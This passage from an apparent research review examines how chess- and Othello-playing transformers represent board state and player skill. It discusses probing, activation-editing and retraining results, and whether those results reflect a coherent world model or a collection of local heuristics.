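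The probes averaged 96.0% accuracy after the first transformer block and 95.9% after the second, compared with 50% for guessing. For a given concept, accuracy barely depended on the rating, with an average standard deviation of 0.57 percentage points across the 11 levels. Probes trained at the highest level still scored about 93% at the lowest. Yet in more than a million positions, Maia-2 blundered at the lowest level and played the best move at the highest.

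Some of this stability is expected from Maia-2's design. The convolutional features don't depend on the rating and stay in the residual stream, so a probe may be reading information that the rating didn't affect. Probing the features before the first block would show how much of the 96% was already present at that point.

### Better moves from a weak setting

If the network keeps the information at low ratings, it should be possible to use it to produce better moves. Jiao and colleagues retrained only the policy head, which holds 8.2% of the network's parameters, and froze everything before it. They trained a separate head for each of 71 concepts, using the move that Maia-2 already chose at its highest level as the right answer.

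The table compares these heads with the group's sparse autoencoder (SAE) edits, which amplified either features linked to each concept or random features. It gives the percentage of positions where the network chose the best move.

| Rating given to Maia-2 | No change | Random features | Concept features | Retrained head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,200 | 14.4 | 16.3 | 42.7 | 82.8 |
| 1,200–1,399 | 44.3 | 45.6 | 57.3 | 85.4 |
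| 1,400–1,599 | 62.1 | 62.9 | 69.8 | 87.0 |
| 1,600–1,799 | 77.9 | 78.1 | 81.9 | 88.3 |
| 1,800–1,999 | 89.4 | 89.4 | 90.7 | 91.2 |

The low starting score is partly due to how the researchers chose the positions. They kept only positions where Maia-2 blunders at the lowest level, so its score at that level is 0% by construction. Any disturbance that changes its move can raise that score but not lower it, which is why the random-feature control matters.

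The control may be weaker than it looks, though. Each edit multiplied the activations of at most 20 of the 16,384 features by between 2 and 20. Most SAE features are inactive in any one position, and multiplying an inactive feature leaves it at zero, so many of the random edits may have amplified nothing. A stronger control would amplify features that are active in the position but belong to a different concept.

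The choice of training positions also helped the retrained heads. A head for threats against an enemy piece on e5, for example, was trained only on positions where the best move deals with that threat, typically by capturing on e5. It could score well by learning to favour captures on e5, even if the network, given a low rating, had not computed that the capture was good. When Jiao and colleagues tested the retrained heads on other concepts' positions, the heads did worse on average than the original head in every rating band except the lowest. This shows that the heads are specialised, but they could be specialised whether they use the network's own evaluation of the move or have only learned to favour certain moves.

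In a more persuasive test, heads trained only on activations from the highest level reached 80.0% in the lowest band. A linear head can only reweight what is already in its input, so at a low rating Maia-2 keeps most of the information needed for these better moves, even if it takes a specialised head to turn that information into a move.

Maia-2's policy head receives no rating input of its own, and Jiao and colleagues don't claim that this is where the model normally adapts to a rating. They also note that their concepts don't cover planning several moves ahead.

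### Deeper attention at higher ratings

Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, studied where in the network the rating makes a difference. He used a version of Maia-3 with 23 million parameters and 8 layers, each with 16 attention heads. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) introduced Maia-3 in *Chessformer: A Unified Architecture for Chess Modeling* (unrelated to Malmborg and Östlund's student project). Its input has one token for each of the 64 squares. Each token contains the square's contents in the current position and the seven before it, and a vector for each player's rating.

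Litman removed one head at a time by subtracting its output from the residual stream, and recorded how much the score of a chosen move changed. If m is the size of that change, the "causal centre of mass" is

C = sum of (layer × m) / sum of m

taken over all 128 heads, with layers numbered from 0 to 7. Suppose only two heads matter, one in layer 2 with m = 2 and one in layer 5 with m = 1. Then C is (4 + 5)/3 = 3. If a higher rating doubles the effect of the layer 5 head and leaves the other alone, C rises to (4 + 10)/4 = 3.5.

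He began with forks that attack the king and queen at once, and raised the rating from 700 to 2,500 in steps of 100. In positions where the fork was the network's first choice at every rating, C rose by 0.88 layers for knight forks and by 0.52 to 0.55 for pawn, bishop and rook forks. It rose at each of the 18 steps for all four pieces. Between 47% and 69% of the total rise came in the first four steps, from 700 to 1,100.

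The network's favourite blunders became less likely as the rating went up, but their centre of mass still moved 0.21 to 0.32 layers deeper, so the rise doesn't just reflect growing confidence in good moves. Litman got a similar result without removing any heads, by decoding the fork's score after each part of the network. The score reached 75% of its final value later at higher ratings.

Even quiet moves, which threaten and capture nothing, shifted deeper. Some of this general shift could come from the measure itself, because adding the same amount to every move's score counts towards m but doesn't change the network's probabilities. If late heads raise or lower all the scores together more strongly at high ratings, C will rise for every move without affecting play. Subtracting the average change across all legal moves would remove this effect. The same effect is less likely to explain the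 result for knight forks, which moved about half a layer further than the best other move in the same positions.

Litman notes that stronger human players also plan further ahead, but a deeper layer does not necessarily mean a longer plan. In his tests on chess puzzles, solutions to mates in three didn't shift detectably further than solutions to mates in one.

One head in layer 2 contributed about the same amount to forks at every rating. For knight forks, one head in layer 5 and one in layer 7 grew four to eight times stronger as the rating rose, and accounted for 30% of the total effect at a rating of 2,500. The layer 5 head seems to attend along knight moves, often towards squares from which a knight could fork two pieces.

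This complicates the idea that a low rating only changes how a network uses its knowledge. If the layer 5 head helps to find forks, the network might do less to detect them when given a low rating. The probes on Maia-2 can't rule this out, even setting aside the difference between the two networks, because Jiao and colleagues' knight-fork concept covers forks already on the board, whereas Litman studied forks that the next move would create. Probing Maia-3 for available forks at different ratings would help show whether, at a low rating, the network fails to detect the fork or detects it but doesn't play it.

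### Ratings and players without a board

Allie, the model in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, is closer to Chess-GPT because it reads moves instead of a board. A vector for each player's rating comes before the first move. Allie also learns from thinking times and game results, so it isn't quite a move-string model.

Allie's rating input lets it match weaker players, but not strong ones. When Allie received its human opponents' ratings, it performed at about 1,134 against players rated around 1,100, but at only 2,136 against players rated around 2,500. Setting the rating to 2,500 and always choosing the most likely move raised its performance against the stronger group to 2,260. Adding a search through an average of 50 continuations per move raised it to 2,528. A higher rating input didn't make up for the missing calculation, and a skill vector in Chess-GPT should have the same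 limit.

A rating in the input can also have almost no effect. *ChessGPT* (2023), which is unrelated to Karvonen's models despite its name, describes a language model trained on chess games and writing about chess. The prompts included both players' ratings in the game's header and an instruction to take them into account, but the model's move scores hardly differed between ratings.

Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Masters*, changed the weights instead of the input. They started from Karvonen's larger model and trained ten copies, each on the games of one grandmaster, counting only that player's moves in the loss. All ten copies became stronger, scoring 57.8% to 65.6% against Stockfish's weakest level, compared with 54.1% for the original, a gain of up to 84 rating points. Each copy trained on about 1,200 to 11,000 games, compared with 16 million in the original training,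 so the copies probably gained more by redirecting existing ability than by learning chess afresh. One illegal move lost the game, and blocking illegal moves raised the five best copies' scores by 11 to 15 percentage points.

The copies picked up some of each player's habits, but not many. On average, training a copy on a grandmaster's games raised its accuracy in predicting his moves by two percentage points. In nine of the ten cases, the copy trained on a player's games predicted his moves better than the other copies did on average.

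Frisoni and colleagues then combined five copies into one network, with a small router that picks two of them at each step. The combined network scored 15 points more than the original model and also beat three control networks whose copies were trained on random mixtures of the same grandmasters' games. The router's top two copies received at least half of the total weight in 99.9% of cases, compared with 18% to 21% in the controls. Roughly this difference would be expected even if the router had learned nothing about style, because copies trained on random mixtures are nearly interchangeable, which leaves a router little basis for favoring any of them.

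Each copy's activations differed most distinctively on its own player's games in layers 10 to 14 of 16. Karvonen's best edits for raising skill in the same model covered layers 12 to 16. This overlap is suggestive, but the grandmasters are all extremely strong, so they differ mostly in style rather than skill.

Badanin trained his model to follow written descriptions of how to play, and found that a prompt to attack at all costs could lower its results. He warns that worse results don't show whether the model is following the prompt by attacking recklessly or simply playing badly. Chess-GPT's play is ambiguous in the same way when the skill vector is subtracted.

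### What carries over to Chess-GPT

The Maia-2 results fit the view that Chess-GPT plays badly after a random opening because it is imitating weak players. They show that a network trained on human moves can blunder even when its activations contain most of the information it needs to choose the best move, but they don't show that Chess-GPT works the same way.

The biggest difference is that Maia-2 receives the correct position at every rating, while Chess-GPT has to reconstruct it. A bad move by Maia-2 therefore can't come from losing track of the pieces, and its stable probe results aren't evidence of how well Chess-GPT tracks the board after 20 random moves.

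The two kinds of model also get information about skill from different sources, and a game's moves can hold clues that a rating leaves out. *Otter* (2026) describes a network that predicts human moves from the board, the players' ratings and the clock. Adding the last 20 moves made it 5.24 percentage points more accurate than a version that used only the position. Chess-GPT could also be using clues such as a player's plans or recent mistakes, and the skill vector might change how it responds to them.

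Jiao and colleagues' tests could be repeated on Chess-GPT. Using games with random openings, one could retrain only the final matrix to predict strong moves, then measure how much better the model plays in held-out games with its activations unedited. A large improvement would suggest that the activations already contained the information. Allie is a useful middle case because it is given a rating but not the board. If probes on Allie stayed accurate when its rating vectors were changed and the moves were kept the same, a model that builds its own board representation would have passed the same test as Maia-2. If the probes became less accurate at low ratings, Maia-2's result might depend on being given the board.

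## Whether the edits show a world model or surface statistics

When Karvonen deleted a pawn from Chess-GPT's activations, most of its next moves were legal on the board without that pawn. Yet Balogh and Jelasity could lead similar models into positions where they played illegal moves. People can cite the first result as evidence that language models build world models, and the second as evidence that they exploit surface statistics. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) describes the same two reactions to neural networks in general, whose successes seem to require understanding and whose failures seem to rule it out.

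Some of this disagreement arises because the two sides often define "world model" differently, and a network can satisfy one definition but fail another.

### A definition that looks inside the network

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, compare two routes from a real game to a description of its board:

φ(game) = g(f₁(α(game)))

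On the left, φ extracts the position from the real board. On the right, α converts the game to moves, f₁ is the network up to some layer, and g is a probe on the activations there. If the two sides agree, the activations contain a world model. Both φ and g have to be simple (g might be linear), because a complicated enough g could compute the board by itself.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg add conditions to exclude trivial cases. One is that a world model counts as "learned" only if no equally simple function can compute the board directly from the text. Counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear map of geography, so finding geography in a language model's activations doesn't show that the model learned it. Chess-GPT probably meets this condition, since probes read the board much better from the trained network than from one with random weights.

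A world model is "emergent" if no simple function can recover it from the network's output. Chess-GPT outputs 32 scores, one per character. A linear function of those scores almost certainly can't recover the contents of all 64 squares.

The condition that the edits test is the causal one:

h(f₂(z)) = φ₂(g(z))

Here z is the activations, f₂ is the rest of the network, and h picks out one aspect of the output, such as which piece moves. The equation holds if the decoded board g(z) is enough to predict that aspect. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg recommend testing the equation on activations that no real input would produce, such as those created by an edit. They also define a stricter version in which the decoded state determines the whole output. Chess-GPT surely fails the stricter version, because its moves also depend on the "+" symbol and probably on its estimate of the players' skill.

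Chess-GPT has a causal world model of the board, at least approximately, by the weaker standard. This standard is deliberately low, since a network only has to represent the current state, not work out how a move would change it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg also accept that a network can meet the definition while relying partly on brittle heuristics, citing Othello-GPT as an example.

### Definitions based on behaviour

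In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) test whether a model's predictions are consistent with any underlying state, without examining its activations. A model "accepts" a continuation if it gives each of its tokens at least a minimum probability.

Their compression test takes two move sequences that lead to the same state, such as d2d4 g8f6 c2c4 and c2c4 g8f6 d2d4. The same continuations are legal after both, so a model fails if it accepts a continuation after one sequence but rejects it after the other.

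The distinction test takes two sequences that lead to different states. Suppose two games reach the same arrangement of pieces, but White's king has moved and returned to e1 in the first game and has never moved in the second. White may castle only in the second, so the continuation e1g1 separates the two states. Vafa and colleagues call the set of shortest continuations that separate two states a Myhill–Nerode boundary, after a theorem about formal languages. The test compares the model's boundary with the true one. Computing the model's whole boundary would take exponentially many predictions, so they sample continuations.

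A model can predict legal next moves very well and still do badly on tests for a coherent world model. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) summarises the Othello results. The model trained on championship games accepted a move after one opening and rejected it after another that led to the same board. When Vafa and colleagues replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. The model trained on random games didn't have these problems. Predicting moves therefore doesn't by itself make a model incoherent, and the choice of training games matters a great deal.

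A system can meet either the internal or the behavioural definition of a world model without meeting the other. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg point out that a lookup table could predict every tic-tac-toe position perfectly without containing a model of the game in any useful sense. A network could also have an accurate, editable representation of the board but use it so inconsistently that it fails the compression test.

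*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) proposes a third approach, the inductive bias probe, which repeatedly fits a model to small artificial datasets and examines how the model extrapolates. In chess, one could assign arbitrary labels to positions, train the model on a few of them, and test whether it gives the same label when a different order of moves leads to the same position. A model that represents the game as board states should tend to do so.

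### Three hypotheses

The edits are more informative if we ask which of three mechanisms they support.

- *Token statistics alone*: the model computes its moves from patterns among the written moves. A probe can decode the board, but nothing that affects the output depends on it.
- *Local rules*: the model does use the decoded board, through many separate rules that each look at a few squares and raise or lower the scores of a few moves. Nothing forces the rules to agree.
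- *One coherent state*: the model keeps a single description of the position, applies the rules of chess to all of it, and updates it after each move.

One position can distinguish a world model from surface statistics. After e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6, White can't castle kingside because the bishop on f1 is in the way. Deleting that bishop from the model's activations makes castling (e1g1) legal on the edited board. If we also move Black's bishop from c8 to a6, it attacks f1, and castling becomes illegal again because a king may not pass through an attacked square, even though f1 and g1 are both empty.

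To test an edit's effect over time, we could delete the f1 bishop once, stop editing, and add the moves a2a3 h7h6 to the text. Both moves are legal with or without the bishop.

| Edit | Token statistics alone | Local rules | One coherent state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the f1 bishop | Castling stays rare | Castling becomes likelier if some rule checks that f1 and g1 are empty | Castling becomes about as likely as on a real board of this kind |
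| Also move Black's bishop to a6 | Castling stays rare | Castling may stay likely, because the rule about empty squares still applies | Castling becomes unlikely again |
| Delete the f1 bishop, then play a2a3 h7h6 | The model moves the bishop as usual | The bishop may be back for some rules and missing for others | The bishop stays missing and castling stays likely |

Looking for interactions like the one with the a6 bishop is more useful than counting how often edits fail. If deleting one piece leaves 92% of moves legal, and failures for different pieces are independent, deleting four pieces would leave about 72% legal (0.92⁴). Separate rules failing independently could produce that decline, but so could a model with a coherent board state, because four edit vectors disturb the residual stream more than one does.

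### Which of these tests exist

Researchers have tested single deletions from the board state thousands of times in chess models, and the results are hard to explain by token statistics alone. In Davis and colleagues' model, random vectors of the same length almost never changed the preferred move, and Chess-GPT made some moves that were legal only on the edited board.

A defender of token statistics could argue that the vector for a pawn on c2 encodes a fact about the text, such as "no move so far has affected c2". The model may well compute the pawn's position this way. But if it tracks such a statistic for every square and uses it to determine which pieces can move where, it effectively represents the board, and the disagreement with the local-rules hypothesis is only about wording.

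There is much less evidence on edits to several pieces. The only chess example comes from Davis and colleagues, who found that moving two black pawns removed a white pawn's legal moves. A local rule about blocked pawns could explain that result. In Othello, Lee and colleagues edited several squares at once with almost no errors, and Baldwin replaced the entire board with more mixed results. Neither study was designed to find cases where two edits interact, and no chess study has looked for them at scale.

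A transformer trained on Sudoku provides another edit involving several facts at once. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (Kniazev and Fijalkow, 2026) found that linear probes read the digit in a cell correctly only about 80% of the time, while probes for whether a digit was present in a given row, column or box were perfect in the middle layers. The network apparently represents the puzzle by its constraints rather than its cells. A chess probe that looks for pieces on squares might similarly miss the variables that matter most, such as which squares are under attack.

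Kniazev and Fijalkow then edited three directions together, so that a digit appeared to be already in a cell's row, column and box. The model's top choice changed in 99% of cases, and with edits at layers 3 and 4 the new choice was valid on the original board 73% to 76% of the time. They take this as a sign that the edited state stayed coherent. The inference is weak, because a model that dropped its first choice and took the next would also tend to pick something valid on the original board. Checking the new choices against the edited constraints would be a better test.

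Nobody seems to have tested the effects of an edit over a series of moves. Karvonen and Davis et al. measured only the next move or token after editing the board representation.

### The true history in earlier tokens

A failed edit is hard to interpret because a transformer keeps a separate vector for every token. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg explain that all information passes from one layer to the next through the whole set of these vectors. The original Othello edits changed only the latest token's vector, so later layers could still recover the true game from the other vectors.

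They suggest that someone may find a way to edit all the tokens at one layer, which would leave no unedited path. Karvonen's edits came closer to this by covering every character position, though with a single vector that probably doesn't suit them all. Such an edit also needs a consistent history. If the f1 bishop is missing at move 3, the researcher has to decide whether it was ever there and edit the earlier positions to match.

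The same feature makes the test over time more informative if the bishop stays missing than if it returns. After a2a3 h7h6, the model has new tokens whose vectors start out unedited. If it builds the board for each token by copying and updating the previous one, the bishop should stay missing, and that result would be strong evidence that the model carries a state forward. If it works out the board afresh from the list of moves, the bishop returns, even if the board is complete and coherent at every token. The bishop's return would therefore count against carrying the state forward but not against coherence.

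There are reasons to expect it to return. Walker and Lyons note that a transformer can revisit all earlier moves at every step, while a recurrent network must compress the past into a state and update it. Their recurrent networks, at about 3 and 8 million parameters, reconstructed exact chess positions much better than a transformer did. So the third hypothesis, taken literally, may require something transformers aren't well suited to do.

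### A bag of heuristics in Othello

The most direct evidence for local rules comes from an analysis of Othello-GPT's components. In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Lin, Schonbrun, Karvonen and colleagues (2024) traced how these components write to the directions that board probes read. They found many independent decision rules, each confined to a small part of the board.

In one of these rules, a neuron in an early layer activates after a move traps a line of discs, and it changes the colour of those discs in the model's representation. Components also frequently strengthened and weakened the decoded board as it passed through the layers, which one wouldn't expect if a single procedure computed it once. The authors' best guess is that the model consists of such heuristics, though they can't rule out that it also contains a more compact algorithm.

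The heuristics are consistent with the successful edits. They both build the model's board representation and use it to predict moves, so changing the representation should change the moves. But they weaken the inference from "edits work" to "the model applies the rules of Othello", because a collection of local rules, unlike a general rule for trapping discs, could work very well on one edge of the board and have a gap on another.

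A reader of the post argues in a comment that a bag of heuristics may be close to the best this architecture can do. Applying one general rule in many places isn't obviously more efficient for a transformer than storing a separate rule for each. If so, the heuristics aren't evidence that training went wrong, and more training wouldn't necessarily replace them with general rules.

Cao and colleagues measured the total probability that the model trained on random games gives to illegal moves. This probability rises as the game goes on and reaches 7.1% at move 58. Gaps in a set of local rules could produce this rise, but so could a coherent board representation that becomes less accurate over a long game.

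Freeborn counts an internal model as understanding if it tracks real regularities and supports reliable predictions, and he allows for degrees of understanding. Under his "Fractured Understanding Hypothesis", deep learning systems often understand their subject, but through fragments that each work locally rather than a few principles that work everywhere. That seems to describe Othello-GPT better than either "world model" or "surface statistics" does.

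### Chess models that had never seen a check

One way to tell whether a model has learned rules or habits is to withhold a situation from training and then test the model on it. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained chess models only on Lichess games without any checks, about 9% of their collection. They then tested the models at the first check in each of 1,704 other games.

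The models had to infer the check from the moves, because their notation has no "+" to mark it. They use one token per move and have 1,970 possible outputs, which matches moves written as start and end squares. That total consists of the 1,792 different moves that queens and knights can make on an empty board, 176 promotions, and two special tokens.

The table gives the range across four model sizes, from 9.7 million to 163 million parameters.

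| Measure | No checks in training (%) | Ordinary training (%) | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human's reply ranked first among the legal replies | 65–68 | 68–71 | 29% for a random choice, 40.5% for ranking moves by how common they are |
| Legal move preferred on both boards of a pair | 65–78 | 93–97 | 0% for a ranking that ignores the board |
| Probability given to legal moves | 45–52 | 85–91 | |

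The pairs in the middle row control for a fixed preference for one move. In each pair, the same piece stands on the same square and has the same two quiet moves, A and B, but only A answers the check on one board and only B does on the other. A model that always picks A gets one board wrong, and random guessing would get both right a quarter of the time. Many pairs share games, and using each game at most once lowers the models' scores to 57–72%.

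These results are evidence against fixed habits, but they don't rule out token statistics. The moves leading up to the two boards also differ, and some moves that answer a check are common even when there is no check. For example, White often plays c2c3 to attack a black bishop that has moved to b4.

The bottom row counts against the idea that the models combine one coherent board state with general rules. In chess, a single rule forbids any move that leaves one's own king under attack. Games without checks contain plenty of evidence for this rule, since kings never step onto attacked squares and pieces that shield the king stay in place. A model that had learned the general rule could apply it to its first check, but these models gave about half their probability to illegal moves. They may have represented the position correctly but learned only special cases of the rule.

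Marosi and Antal found further evidence for this when they trained the smallest model on 3,072 examples of replies to knight checks, which no piece can block. The probability it assigned to legal moves rose from 57% to 90% at knight checks. In positions where blocking was the only legal answer, that probability fell from 39% to 35%, and training on the same number of ordinary moves lowered it by the same amount. Training on forced blocks raised the probability in those positions to 89%. The model seems to have learned answering knight checks and blocking as separate skills, although one rule of chess covers both. The experiment used one training run per set of examples and only 92 blocking positions, so it needs repeating.

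Other results suggest that the models had more relevant knowledge than their moves showed. In a related experiment, the training games included checks, but training ignored the models' predictions of the replies. Marosi and Antal then trained these models on either the real replies or a scrambled version in which every move stood for some other move. Models trained from scratch needed almost the same amount of data for both tasks. The partly trained models needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data for the scrambled version as for the real one. What they had already learned helped specifically with answering checks, as an internal board would.

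They also edited these models. They found a small set of directions through which an attack on a square makes the model less likely to move the king there, and replaced the activations along those directions with their average. This removed 50% to 64% of the effect, so the models do use those directions. But with the edit still in place, learning to answer checks took only 2.9% more data than with a random edit of the same size. The models could presumably get the same information in other ways, which is easier to explain if they use many overlapping rules than if they rely on one central representation of the board.

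### What the skill estimate adds

A player's rating is a fact about the people who produced the text, and no rule of chess determines it from the position. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg still allow a world model to include such facts. In one of their main examples, a network trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, the "world" includes the reviewer's feelings. A single neuron tracked whether the reviewer was pleased, and fixing it at 0 produced negative reviews, while fixing it at 1 produced positive ones.

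Chess-GPT's skill vector could qualify in the same way, since editing with it changes how well the model plays. The case is weaker than for the board, because the edit may change more than the model's estimate of skill.

If the skill edit does what it appears to do, training a model to predict moves can lead it to represent something about the players as well as the state of the game. This broadens the claim that such models represent hidden causes of their text. The edit doesn't help much in choosing between the three hypotheses about the board, because a model could estimate skill from the choice of opening or the frequency of captures without representing the board.

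The skill estimate complicates the compression test. Two routes to the same position can suggest players of different skill, for example if one route wastes several moves. A good predictor of human play should expect more blunders after the clumsy route. Suppose the threshold for accepting a move is 1%, and the model gives a legal blunder 2% after the clumsy route and 0.5% after the other. The test counts this as incoherence, although both predictions may be right. This could explain some of the championship Othello model's failures, while the model trained on random games had no player skill to estimate.

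Combining the two kinds of edit could test whether the model's estimate of a player's skill depends on its represented board. Suppose White has just played a bishop to g5, where Black's queen attacks it and a knight on f3 defends it. Deleting the knight from the model's activations would turn a sound move into a blunder on the model's board without changing the text. If this lowered the model's estimate of White's skill, and deleting an irrelevant piece did not, the model must be using its represented board to estimate skill as well as to find legal moves.
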